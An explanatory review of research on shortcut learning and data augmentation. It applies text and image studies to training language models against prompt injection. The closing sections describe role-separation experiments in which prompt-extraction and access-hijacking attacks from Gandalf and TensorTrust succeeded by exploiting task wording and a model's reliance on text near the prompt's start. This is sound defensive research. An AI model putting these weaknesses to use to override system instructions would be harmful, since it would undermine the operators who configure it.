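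The same analysis explains why a repair can cause new errors, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. Suppose only shortcut 2 is wrong on an input. Before the repair, the intended cue and shortcut 1 together outweigh shortcut 2 by 6.33 to 2.20, so the model is right only because one shortcut compensates for the other. After the repair, shortcut 1 no longer counts, and shortcut 2 outweighs the intended cue by 2.20 to 1.73.

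Alavi also proves that accuracy on the worst-affected group of inputs never falls as coverage grows, though accuracy on other groups may. In simulations, accuracy moved in the predicted direction in 99.4 per cent of 19,200 comparisons. When only half of the training inputs were altered, 35 per cent of the predicted losses occurred, which fits the milder results of the mixed training set above. Deep networks trained on images also showed the Whac-a-Mole effect, and their accuracy on the worst-affected group did not fall. The theorems cover only linear models with independent shortcuts, and shortcuts in real text are unlikely to be independent.

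Covering only some shortcuts also makes mistakes in the augmentation more harmful. An automatic editor may damage the intended cue while the example keeps its old label. In the version of the example where shortcut 2 agrees 80 per cent of the time, if the augmentation covers only shortcut 1, about 7 per cent of the altered examples can be damaged in this way before the model comes to rely on shortcut 2. With both shortcuts covered, the limit is 50 per cent. The danger is greater when every cue is otherwise perfect and training continues until the model fits every example. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single damaged example among 1,000 reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero. Regularisation, which discourages large weights, restored some tolerance to damaged examples.

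### Which cue training prefers

If several cues predict the label perfectly, as role and some shortcut may both do in a set of training prompts, log-odds cannot rank them. According to Alavi's analysis, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then tends towards a solution that uses every uncovered cue and gives more weight to those with a larger numerical signal in the input. The model can therefore give a perfectly reliable intended cue less weight than shortcuts if the intended cue's signal is faint.

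Neural networks do not always rely on the most predictive cue either. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites an experiment by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks sometimes preferred a cue with a simple linear relation to the label over a more predictive cue without one. The paper concludes that a cue's predictive value is only one of the factors that determine what a model uses.

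In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) studied very simple cues in pretrained language models. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a large model with less computation, by leaving its original parameters fixed and training small additional matrices. The researchers inserted a single token, a date, into training texts of one class, then inserted such a date into all 25,000 test texts. A model trained on unaltered data split the test texts 14,003 to 10,997 between the two classes, while a model trained with the date in one class assigned 24,686 of them to that class.

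This shows that fine-tuning readily picks up a trivial cue, but not that the model preferred the cue because it was easy. The date occurred in only one class, so it was also an extremely reliable cue wherever it appeared. The paper is inconsistent about whether this experiment altered half or all of the training examples, so it is hard to tell how much the model could have gained from the rest of the text.

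Increasing the size of the added matrices, called their rank, had opposite effects in two conditions. With a single token inserted at the start of the text, the loss of accuracy grew from 4.1 percentage points at rank 1 to 11.3 at rank 64. When inserted tokens made up a tenth of each altered text, the loss fell from 2.5 to 1.2 points. A developer therefore cannot infer from the data alone which cue a model relies on, because that depends partly on the training method.

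It also depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length, in bits, is

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the length of a description of the model p, N is the number of examples and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label due to the model's errors. With little data, the first term dominates and the simplest rule wins. As N grows, a more complex rule becomes worthwhile if it predicts better.

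Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and uses half an extra bit per label, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and uses a tenth of an extra bit per label. The intended rule gives the shorter total once there are more than 2,250 examples. If counterexamples raise the shortcut's excess to one bit per label, that threshold falls to 1,000, so augmentation can help even if it does not make the shortcut useless. But suppose a third rule takes 10,000 bits, uses no extra bits per label and relies on peculiarities of the training environments. Beyond 90,000 examples, this rule gives the shortest total, and the model uses it instead of the intended one.

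Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured digits with small watermarks switched between cues in the order their theory predicts. So training does not always favour the easiest cue. More data can eliminate an easy shortcut, but it can also lead the model to a more elaborate one.

Pretraining raises another objection, because it changes which cues are easy to learn. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that models pretrained to predict hidden words from their context rely less on a misleading word in later training, because they have already learned how that word depends on the words around it. A chat model likewise has much more than the surface of the text to draw on when fine-tuning begins.

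It is doubtful that pretraining helps with role separation. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models are particularly good at marking the first tokens of a text, and have weaker mechanisms for role delimiters because pretraining data contain few of them. If so, pretraining made it easy for models to rely on the wrong cue, position at the start of the text. They do not test this guess. More generally, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes it as unclear how to reduce shortcuts effectively when developers pretrain a model on general data and then fine-tune it.

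### When the intended cue is hard to learn

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, measured how the difficulty of the intended cue affects augmentation. They trained small networks from scratch to classify sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2. The intended cue, which always gave the right label, ranged from whether the sequence contained a 1 (easiest) to whether two adjacent numbers were equal (hardest).

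The 200,000 initial training examples had either both cues or neither, so the shortcut, like the intended cue, always gave the right label. Jha and colleagues then added two kinds of counterexamples, up to 100,000 of each. Shortcut-only examples contained a 2 but not the intended cue, and were labeled negative. Intended-only examples contained the intended cue but no 2, and were labeled positive.

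The networks learned to use the easiest intended cue even when there was only one shortcut-only example for every 10,000 examples with both cues. With the hardest intended cue, repeated numbers, they stopped relying on the 2 when shortcut-only examples were as common as examples with both cues, but they mostly failed to use the repeated numbers instead. They did better only when the training data also contained a very large number of intended-only examples.

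Adding a small number of counterexamples could do harm. As intended-only examples increased to about 2,000, or 1 per cent of the training data, accuracy on positive examples rose while accuracy on negative ones stayed level or fell. Jha and colleagues infer that the networks were still using the shortcut, but had switched from treating the absence of a 2 as a sign of a negative label to treating it as a sign of a positive one. With more counterexamples, all the accuracies rose together, which is possible only if a network has begun to use the intended cue.

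The kind of counterexample mattered as much as the number. Across all the experiments, training on shortcut-only examples improved accuracy on other shortcut-only examples but had no significant effect on accuracy on intended-only ones. For the hardest cue, when the training data had ten or fewer intended-only examples, adding shortcut-only examples did not help the networks recognise the intended cue by itself, however many were added.

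The same problem could arise in training against prompt injection, if the model's shortcut is to follow whatever reads like an instruction. An injected command is a shortcut-only example because it reads like an instruction but comes from an untrusted source. A collection of known attacks supplies thousands of these. An intended-only example would be a trusted instruction that doesn't read like one, such as a system prompt mentioning that all readers of the summaries speak only French. Attack collections wouldn't normally include such examples, because they aren't attacks. Judging by the toy results, a model trained this way could learn to distrust the commands it has seen without learning to judge instructions by their source.

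The parallel is limited because Jha and colleagues used networks of about 13 million parameters with no pretraining, and they caution that large pretrained language models may behave differently. They also tested only one initial training set size, so they cannot say whether the harmful amount is a fixed number of examples (about 2,000) or a share of the data (about 1 per cent).

Their results with the easy cue point to a different remedy, making the intended cue easier to learn. Jha and colleagues suggest that this could be more worthwhile than augmentation alone, and Wang and colleagues pursue it by strengthening the signal that marks the source of each token. The three-cue example shows how the two remedies can work together. If the developer randomises shortcut 1, raising the intended cue's reliability from 85 to just over 90 per cent is enough for it to outweigh the other shortcut. Without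 augmentation, it would need a reliability of about 99.9 per cent to outweigh both. In current prompt formats, the intended cue may well rarely be the easiest to learn, but developers can change the format.

### Whether the repairs ever end

Even if all four premises hold at the outset, they do not imply that the series of repairs is endless. Wang and colleagues found and repaired two shortcuts, which shows that a second can appear after the first is repaired. Two cases cannot establish that there will always be another, and Wang and colleagues themselves say only that this is "likely".

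In Alavi's model, the series of repairs must end because there are finitely many shortcuts and each repair permanently removes one. The developer is finished once the remaining shortcuts together weigh less than the intended cue, and always repairing the shortcut with the greatest weight achieves this in the fewest repairs. To find that shortcut, the developer randomises each candidate in turn and measures how much the model's output changes.

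That procedure works only if developers test the right candidate cues. Nobody has a complete list of the cues in ordinary text, and a developer who finds no further shortcut may not have thought of the next one. Alavi also cites a proof that two causal explanations can fit exactly the same training data but differ on which cues will stay reliable, so the training data can't settle the question. The find-and-fix argument therefore gives developers good reason to look for a new shortcut after each repair, but it does not show that they will always find one.

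## Training on known attacks in text and image models

Since at least 2017, researchers have tested how broadly a repair works by training a model on one kind of misleading input and testing it on another. They call it transfer when the model also improves on inputs unlike those in its training data. The early studies used question-answering models and image classifiers far smaller than today's chat models, but the researchers knew exactly how their training and test inputs differed, which is seldom true of attacks on a chat model.

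### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, studied SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a span of text from the paragraph. They suspected that models looked for a sentence that shared many words with the question and took the answer from there. To test this, they added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it.

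In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer is John Elway. The added sentence gives the jersey number of a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model that had answered correctly then answered Jeff Dean.

The usual score for this task is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100. Across 16 published models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the paragraphs contained distractors. People's F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when each person saw one randomly chosen distractor per paragraph.

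Jia and Liang then retrained one of the models, BiDAF, on the original examples and on versions with a distractor added. The distractor was always the last sentence of the paragraph, and its fake answer came from a short fixed list, so any person's name became "Jeff Dean". For a further test, they moved the distractor to the beginning of the paragraph and used a new list, in which the person was "Charles Babbage".

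| Test paragraphs | F1, original training | F1, training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Familiar distractor, at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| New fake answers, at the beginning | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining raised F1 by 35.6 points on the familiar distractors but by only 4.9 on the altered ones, even though the altered sentences exploited the same weakness. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Retraining clearly blocked the familiar triggers without removing the shortcut. A developer who tested only the first two rows of the table would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

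The altered test changed both the distractors' position and their fake answers, so it could not show which mattered more. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) separated the two using a stronger model. It compared training on the original data, on data with Jia and Liang's distractors, and on data with more varied distractors. In both augmented sets, a fifth of the examples contained distractors.

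| Training data | No distractor | End | Beginning | Random position | Beginning, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| Distractors at the end, fixed fake answers | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| Random position, varied fake answers | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The model trained on distractors at the end lost 27.59 F1 points when they were moved to the beginning, and another 5.11 when the fake answers were also changed. It had therefore relied mainly on the distractors' position. When the distractors were in random positions, 77 per cent of the model's errors were answers taken from them.

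In the varied training set, Wang and Bansal inserted each distractor at a random point, much as Chen and colleagues later varied the position of injected instructions. They also replaced the fixed list of fake answers with real answers to other SQuAD questions. The model could then no longer use position to recognise a distractor, and particular names were of little help. Its F1 was between 76 and 78 wherever the distractor appeared. It lost 2.6 points on the familiar distractors, compared with the model trained only on those, and about one point on ordinary paragraphs.

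Arrangements other than random placement also worked. Wang and Bansal also trained models on distractors always placed at the beginning, at the end or in the middle.

| Position in training | F1, distractor at the end | F1, distractor at the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| End | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

The model trained on distractors in the middle did well on both tests, although it had seen no distractor in either place. This is probably because many correct answers also lie in the middle of a paragraph, so a model cannot safely ignore that part and has to identify the distractor some other way. If so, training can protect against distractors in new positions without covering every position, as long as the examples make position useless as a cue.

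These tests all used variants of one distractor recipe, so they cannot show that the model had stopped relying on every form of word overlap. Wang and Bansal tried to give the model a better alternative to word overlap by adding input features that mark synonyms and antonyms. With ordinary training, the features raised F1 on paragraphs with a distractor at the end by only about 2 points, to 44.60. With varied distractors in the training data, the features raised F1 from 76.95 to 78.91 and restored almost all of the accuracy lost on ordinary paragraphs.

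Wang and Bansal infer that ordinary SQuAD data contain too few misleading examples to teach a model to use features that make the intended cue easier to read. Adding these features therefore helped little until the training data also included more misleading examples. Even then, a third of the remaining errors came from the distractor. Most of the others were on questions that the model also got wrong without the distractor.

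### From one grammatical construction to others

A more demanding test is whether training on one grammatical construction helps a model handle others. McCoy and colleagues, who built the HANS test of the word-overlap rule, trained models on examples of all 30 of its sentence templates. The models then did much better on HANS, but the researchers note that the models may have memorised the templates. The models also improved on a separate set of sentence pairs about comparisons, which used different vocabulary. That gain was large for short sentences but modest for long ones.

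Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used only one construction. They swapped the subject and object of sentences from the MNLI training set, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the second sentence as not implied by the first. The largest set had 1,215 such pairs, compared with 297,000 ordinary training examples.

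They wanted to decide between two explanations of why BERT, a pretrained language model, had adopted the overlap rule. The first is that BERT already represents who did what to whom, but MNLI contains too few examples in which this matters. If so, adding a few examples should be enough to correct the problem, and the benefit should spread to other constructions. The second is that pretraining has not given BERT the necessary information about grammar, so it would have to learn each construction separately from many examples.

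Adding swapped pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy from 28 to 73 per cent on HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Its accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test stayed at 84 per cent. With only 405 swapped pairs, it reached 71 per cent on the same HANS pairs. Training on pairs with shuffled words and random labels did not help, so BERT needed examples that showed how word order affects meaning.

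Results were mixed for constructions absent from the added pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training on the largest set. It also covers pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer, because a model could improve on the other pairs just by answering "not implied" more often.

| Construction | Overlap rule wrong | Overlap rule right |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clauses | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 |
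| Prepositional phrases | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 |
| Conjunctions | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 |
| Passives | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 |

For relative clauses, the average of the two columns rose from 66 to 86 per cent, so BERT got better at distinguishing valid conclusions from invalid ones. The average also rose for prepositional phrases and, by a smaller amount, for conjunctions. This supports the first explanation, since BERT could hardly have learned about relative clauses from sentences with swapped subjects and objects unless it already encoded some information about such clauses.

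For passives, average accuracy fell from about 50 to 40 per cent, which is below chance. After augmentation, BERT accepted 87 per cent of invalid conclusions from passive sentences but only 67 per cent of valid ones. An example of an invalid conclusion is that senators helped managers when the senators "were helped by" the managers. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining may not have given it a strong representation of passives.

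Alternatively, BERT may have learned to reject any conclusion that swapped the two nouns. That rule was right for all the added pairs, but it fails on passives because turning a passive sentence into an active one swaps the nouns without changing the meaning. BERT would then have learned a new shortcut along with its better handling of relative clauses.

HANS also tests two related shortcuts. One is to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words, so that "The managers near the scientist shouted" would imply "The scientist shouted". Accuracy rose from 5 to 23 per cent on pairs where this assumption is wrong but fell from 99 to 85 per cent on pairs where it is right, so the average rose by only 2 points. The other shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies every complete clause or phrase within it, and the average for that one rose by 1.5 points. Most of the apparent transfer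 to these shortcuts came from a greater tendency to answer "not implied".

### Counterfactually augmented data

Swapping subjects and objects by rule limits the new examples to what the rule can produce. To make counterfactually augmented data, people instead edit an existing example as little as possible so that its correct label changes. An editor might turn "The plot is dull from start to finish" into "The plot is gripping from start to finish" and change the label from negative to positive. The film's title, its genre and the length of the review stay the same, so they appear equally often with both labels and can't help a model predict the sentiment.

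Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, applied the method to film reviews and natural language inference. *PairCFR* (2024), which trains on the same data, reports 2,440 reviews with one edited version each and 2,266 inference pairs with four each. For each of the two other labels, editors revised the premise of a pair in one version and the hypothesis in another.

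One known shortcut in inference data is to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. A small network given only the hypotheses scored 69 per cent on the test set of SNLI, the dataset from which the pairs came. When an editor revises the premise, the same hypothesis appears with a different label, which makes this guess less reliable. After Kaushik and colleagues retrained the network on original and edited pairs together, it scored 44 per cent, so the edits had removed much of the information that the hypothesis alone gave about the label.

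Models that saw both sentences also changed. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on three test sets.

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 3,300 with edited premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with edited hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |

With the same number of training pairs, models trained on the mixed set scored 20 points higher on edited premises and 4.3 points lower on original pairs than models trained on original pairs alone. Adding more original pairs did not make up the difference on edited premises, where even 500,000 of them gave only 54.3 per cent. But the same editing procedure produced the edited training and test pairs, so this was closer to an i.i.d. test than a test of transfer.

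Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested generalisation and robustness more widely. Models trained on the augmented SNLI data did no better than models trained on unaugmented data of similar size, and could do worse on challenge examples. Huang and colleagues conclude that crowdsourcing such edits in the ordinary way does not appear to be an effective way to build training data. Kaushik and colleagues measured their earlier gains on text produced by the same kind of editing, so the two results are compatible.

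Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, examined when such data fail to help. One explanation is that the edits change only some of the features that matter. A reviewer can express a verdict through an adjective, sarcasm, a comparison with a better film or a remark about leaving early. An editor who has to change as little as possible will usually change the adjective. If the remark about leaving early stays in place, it appears once with each label, and the model learns to treat it as irrelevant, like the film's title. Minimal edits can therefore teach a model to ignore part of the intended cue along with the shortcut.

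Kaushik and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The model trained only on edited premises scored 66.3 per cent on other edited premises but 50.1 per cent on edited hypotheses. A model trained on half as many original pairs scored 59.5 per cent on edited hypotheses. Learning to respond to changes in the premise evidently didn't teach the model to respond to changes in the hypothesis.

If narrow edits are the problem, more varied ones should help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews with the opposite sentiment, allowing larger changes than a minimal edit. Training on the rewritten reviews improved sentiment classification on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, but it worked better than training on manual edits only in some settings, so the support is partial.

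### Rewriting by language models since 2025

Large language models have made it easy to rewrite whole datasets, either to insert a shortcut or to vary one. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did both for misinformation detectors, which classify news items or social-media posts as true or false. They had a language model rewrite items to give them a chosen property, such as a formal or informal tone, while keeping the factual content. They paired the property with one label in training and the other in the test.

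A detector built on BERT had an average accuracy of 78.1 per cent on 16 datasets under standard training. Its accuracy fell to 8.8 per cent when the inserted property was tone and 7.0 per cent when it was simple or complex vocabulary. These scores are far below chance, so the detector must have been relying on the inserted property, which led it to mostly wrong answers. Three detectors designed to resist misleading cues also scored only 6.8 to 16.1 per cent on the vocabulary test.

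Scores changed much less for large language models that classified the items from a prompt, without training on the datasets. One scored 53.9 per cent normally and 54.3 per cent on the vocabulary test. These models could not learn the inserted shortcut because they saw no training examples, but they were also much less accurate to begin with.

Two other properties had little effect. When the language model imitated writers of different ages or genders, the BERT detector still scored 73 to 74 per cent. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the shortcut was probably too faint for the detector to learn. Human judges could hardly tell which kind of writer the model was imitating, and their agreement with the intended property was 0.035, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

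Wan and colleagues propose augmenting the training data with paraphrases, factual summaries and versions with normalised sentiment. They report that this consistently made five detectors more robust to inserted shortcuts across the 16 datasets. An advantage over manual edits is that a paraphrase or summary changes many features of the wording at once, without the developer having to name them.

Some of the gain may still come from similarity between the augmentations and the shortcuts used in the tests. The inserted shortcuts include general paraphrasing and changes of sentiment, and two of the three augmentations alter phrasing and sentiment. The tests with tone and vocabulary shortcuts are more informative about transfer, although paraphrasing may well change these too.

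### Noise and other image corruptions

Researchers can measure transfer more finely in image classifiers because they can distort the same pictures in many ways and control the strength of each distortion. Two well-known studies reached opposite conclusions about whether training on one distortion protects against others.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained standard image networks (ResNet-50) to sort pictures into 16 categories. Networks trained on one distortion did better than people on it. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance (6.25 per cent) on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

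Training an image network on many distortions does not guarantee that it will handle a new one, even one that looks very similar to a distortion it was trained on. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight kinds of distortion at once, including one of two kinds of noise but not the other. The networks became highly accurate on all eight but reached only 11 to 14 per cent on the noise they had not seen. A network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70 per cent.

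In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) obtained much better results with Gaussian noise, which adds a normally distributed random amount to each pixel. They tested on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 corruptions at five strengths each, divided into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Training a ResNet-50 further with noise in half of the pictures raised its average accuracy from 39.2 to 49.4 per cent. On the 12 corruptions other than noise, average accuracy still rose from 42.3 to 47.1 per cent. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed.

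| Corruption | Accuracy before | Accuracy after noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 24% | 57% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 38% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% |
| Low contrast | 39% | 39% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% |

Impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, so its row conflicts most directly with the earlier study. Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference to the far stronger noise in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues. In Rusak and colleagues' own tests, noise strength had a large effect on the result. A single well-chosen strength transferred better to non-noise corruptions than a mixture of several strengths did.

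The studies differ in other ways that may matter as much. Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on about a fifth of the usual pictures. Rusak and colleagues started from a network that already classified clean pictures well, and kept half of the pictures clean during further training. They got worse results when they trained from scratch with noise. A network that already recognises objects may only need to learn which of its existing features remain useful in noise, much as BERT needed few examples to start using grammatical features it had already learned.

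The pattern within the table also probably arises because noise disturbs the fine detail of a picture, so a network trained on noise learns to rely less on that detail. This helps when blurring, pixelation or compression damages the detail. Fog and low contrast instead weaken the differences between large areas, which a noise-trained network would use more. The average gain of 4.8 points outside the noise category therefore combines substantial improvements on some corruptions with none on others.

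Several results suggest that transfer depends on how closely the training distortion resembles the test distortion. When Rusak and colleagues trained on speckle noise, which is not one of the 15 test corruptions, accuracy on the three that are types of noise roughly doubled, to an average of 54 per cent. Accuracy on the other 12 rose by only about 2 points. They also trained on adversarial noise, which a second network generates to mislead the classifier. Accuracy on snow was 39 per cent when neighbouring pixels in the noise varied together, forming small clumps, and 36 per cent when each pixel varied independently. They attribute the difference to the clumps' resemblance to snow.

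This resemblance can make a benchmark look more demanding than it is. Speckle noise is one of ImageNet-C's validation corruptions, which let developers tune a method without using the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues (2021) note in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that the validation set is perceptually similar to the test set, so a method can succeed on both and still fail on a corruption that resembles neither. Rusak and colleagues raise a related concern about a competing method that uses an augmentation resembling the JPEG corruption in the test set.

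The three image studies are compatible if transfer depends on how similarly the network processes two corruptions. Training on Gaussian noise helped greatly with other noise, moderately with blur and compression, and not at all with fog. Salt-and-pepper and uniform noise look alike to people, but robustness did not transfer between them. Visual similarity therefore does not reliably predict transfer, at least for networks trained from scratch with strong noise.

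Choosing the hardest possible training examples does not make the protection broader. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 given conventional adversarial training, in which the attacks are tiny changes to each picture. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 29.1 per cent, compared with 39.2 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. On fog, the figures were 5.8 and 45.8 per cent. Some of this loss was general, since its accuracy on clean pictures was also about 15 points lower. But it did better than the ordinary network on pixelation, so the training had made it more robust to some changes and much less robust to others.

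More recent work on images is generally favourable to augmentation, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes it as consistently improving robustness to corruptions. This is compatible with the earlier results, which showed no gain on fog, because average robustness can improve without improving for every corruption. The same paper measured how many of a network's internal features remain stable under Gaussian noise and under fog. Stable features became scarcer in the deeper layers, which are closer to the final decision. The problem therefore lies partly in how networks combine the details of a picture, not only in how they register individual pixels.

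### What predicts transfer

In these text and image studies, augmentation usually helps less as the test inputs become less like the training examples. Noise training raised accuracy by about 31 points on the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C and by 4.8 points on the rest, so only about 15 per cent of the gain carried over. In Jia and Liang's distractor experiment, only 14 per cent carried over. The similarity of these two figures is a coincidence, since the tasks and scores differ.

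Adversarial training of question-answering models fits the same pattern. It slightly alters the numbers that represent each word, whereas a distractor is a sentence added to the paragraph. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports a gain of about 5 per cent in F1 on distractor tests, while training on distractors brought gains of more than 30 points in the earlier experiments. The models were different, so the size of the gap is only indicative. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) concludes that the method improves general performance but is not designed to defend against distractors.

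Overall similarity between the added examples and the new ones does not fully explain whether an improvement carries over. A distractor at the beginning of a paragraph is almost identical to one at the end, yet moving it lowered the score of Wang and Bansal's model by more than 27 points. A relative clause is less like a swapped subject and object, yet BERT's improvement carried over to it. It is more precise to ask whether the rule the model learned from the added examples still gives the right answer on the new ones. A model that has learned to ignore the last sentence will fail when the distractor moves, however similar the two paragraphs are otherwise.

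Augmentation is more likely to teach a model a widely applicable rule when the added examples share no other feature that identifies them, such as a fixed position or a short list of names, and when the model can already use the intended cue. BERT could apparently use the cue for relative clauses but not for passives, and the question-answering model benefited from information about antonyms only when the training data also made that information useful. The eight distortions used by Geirhos and colleagues show that adding variety without meeting these conditions may achieve very little.

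A developer can check the first condition before training by testing whether a simple classifier can tell the added examples from the ordinary ones using only their position, length, format or vocabulary. If it can, the larger model may learn to do the same, and the developer should test that model on examples that lack the feature. The second condition is harder to check in advance. The most direct test is to add a few hundred examples of one kind, as Min and colleagues did, and see whether performance improves on kinds that were left out, including cases where the old shortcut gives the right answer.

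## Cases where one shortcut replaced another

In their main experiments on role separation, Wang and colleagues used data augmentation to fix one shortcut, then found that the model relied on another. They trained only on harmless examples and kept all the attacks for testing, so a model could not score well by memorising attacks.

### Harmless training examples, hostile tests

The first training set had about 2,300 examples, built from 50 system instructions for tasks such as summarising, translating and checking grammar. Each user text, like the question about humans living forever, could be read either as material for the system's task or as a separate request. GPT-4 wrote the user texts, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the desired responses after being explicitly told to treat those texts as material for the task.

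The tests used a different task, access control. The system prompt told the model to grant access only if the user's text contained a password, and the attacks came from online games in which players try to outwit such a model. Three of the four attack collections contain attempts to extract the system prompt, and the fourth, TensorTrust hijacking, contains attempts to gain access without the password. Wang and colleagues used all 114 attacks in Gandalf Summarization and 500 from each of the others. The table gives the share that Llama-3-8B handled correctly.

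| Training | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust extraction | TensorTrust hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| First training set | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
| With swapped examples added | 94% | 94% | 96% | 72% |

After training on the harmless examples alone, the model resisted most Gandalf attacks, but two-thirds of the TensorTrust attacks still worked. To check their findings, Wang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the same training, and it scored 99, 100, 70 and 37 per cent. Gemma's chat template had no system role, so they added one.

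### Task type

Wang and colleagues examined simple attacks that succeeded against Llama. In one, the user asked for a grammar check, and the model did the check instead of looking for the password. The training set contained similar tasks, always in the system part of the input. The model might therefore have learned to treat certain types of task as instructions, whether they came from the system or the user.

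To test this, they swapped the contents of the system and user parts in their validation examples and left everything else unchanged. A model that separates roles should respond differently after the swap, because the former instruction is now only data, but the responses stayed largely the same.

The swap test shows that the wording affected the model more than the role did. It is less clear whether task type was the feature of the wording that mattered. An instruction to classify "the question in the input text" refers to another text, while a question about immortality does not, so the pair makes sense only if the first is the instruction. A model could use that reference to identify the instruction, regardless of task type.

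Adding swapped examples to the training set addresses both possibilities because the swap moves the whole wording. This repair nearly tripled the score on TensorTrust extraction and more than doubled it on hijacking (last row of the table). The change on Gandalf Summarization was about five attacks and could be due to chance.

Longer training cannot explain the gains. Llama's further training stopped after 500 steps of two examples each, about 1,000 examples in total and fewer than half as many as in its first training. Llama also still classified 98 per cent of ordinary password attempts correctly, so the fine-tuned models had not simply learned to deny access every time.

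### Distance from the start of the text

These scores could have been taken as evidence that the shortcut had been removed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that such evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, and do not establish that it uses meaningful features instead. Wang and colleagues next varied the system prompts, which had all consisted of the key instruction alone. Developers often put general remarks or background information before that instruction.

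The model's resistance to Gandalf Summarization attacks collapsed when a line calling it an AI assistant and some general advice, such as to safeguard truth and accuracy, were inserted before the key instruction. The same text had a much smaller effect after the key instruction.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler attack to measure the effect on a single token. The system prompt asks whether the user's text contains a password, and the answer should be "Yes" or "No". The user's text tries to make the reply begin with some other word. They compared the scores that the model gave these words as its next token. Without any inserted sentences, the model resisted every attack. The first insertions reduced the share it resisted to below 50 per cent, and further insertions reduced it gradually.

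The inserted sentences add meaning as well as distance, so two more tests varied distance alone. One put blank tokens before the key instruction. The other changed the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence, so that the key instruction appeared further from the start even though the text was the same. As the distance grew in both tests, the model gradually stopped treating the system's text as instructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model gave special authority to the text nearest the start and treated everything after it alike, including the key instruction and the user's attack.

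Distance matters, but it may not explain everything. The decline in these two tests was gradual, while the first inserted sentences caused a sudden fall. If the model follows whichever instruction comes first, that would better explain the sudden fall, because it would then follow the general advice instead of the key instruction. The altered position IDs were also unlike any numbering in the fine-tuning data, which could have disrupted the model for reasons other than distance.

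Wang and colleagues also addressed this shortcut by adding training prompts with general sentences inserted at random before the key instruction. They report that this reduced the problem, although their position-enhanced fine-tuning, which changes the position IDs during training, worked better. The test used the same kind of sentence as the added prompts, so the model may partly have learned to skip general advice. A stronger test would put something unfamiliar before the key instruction, such as a long product description.

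### Whether the first repair created the second shortcut

Wang and colleagues treat the two discoveries as an example of their find-and-fix cycle. The cycle would be more worrying if each repair created a new weakness than if it only revealed an old one. The paper doesn't show which happened, because it describes the insertion test only after the swap repair and gives no insertion results for the model trained on the first dataset.

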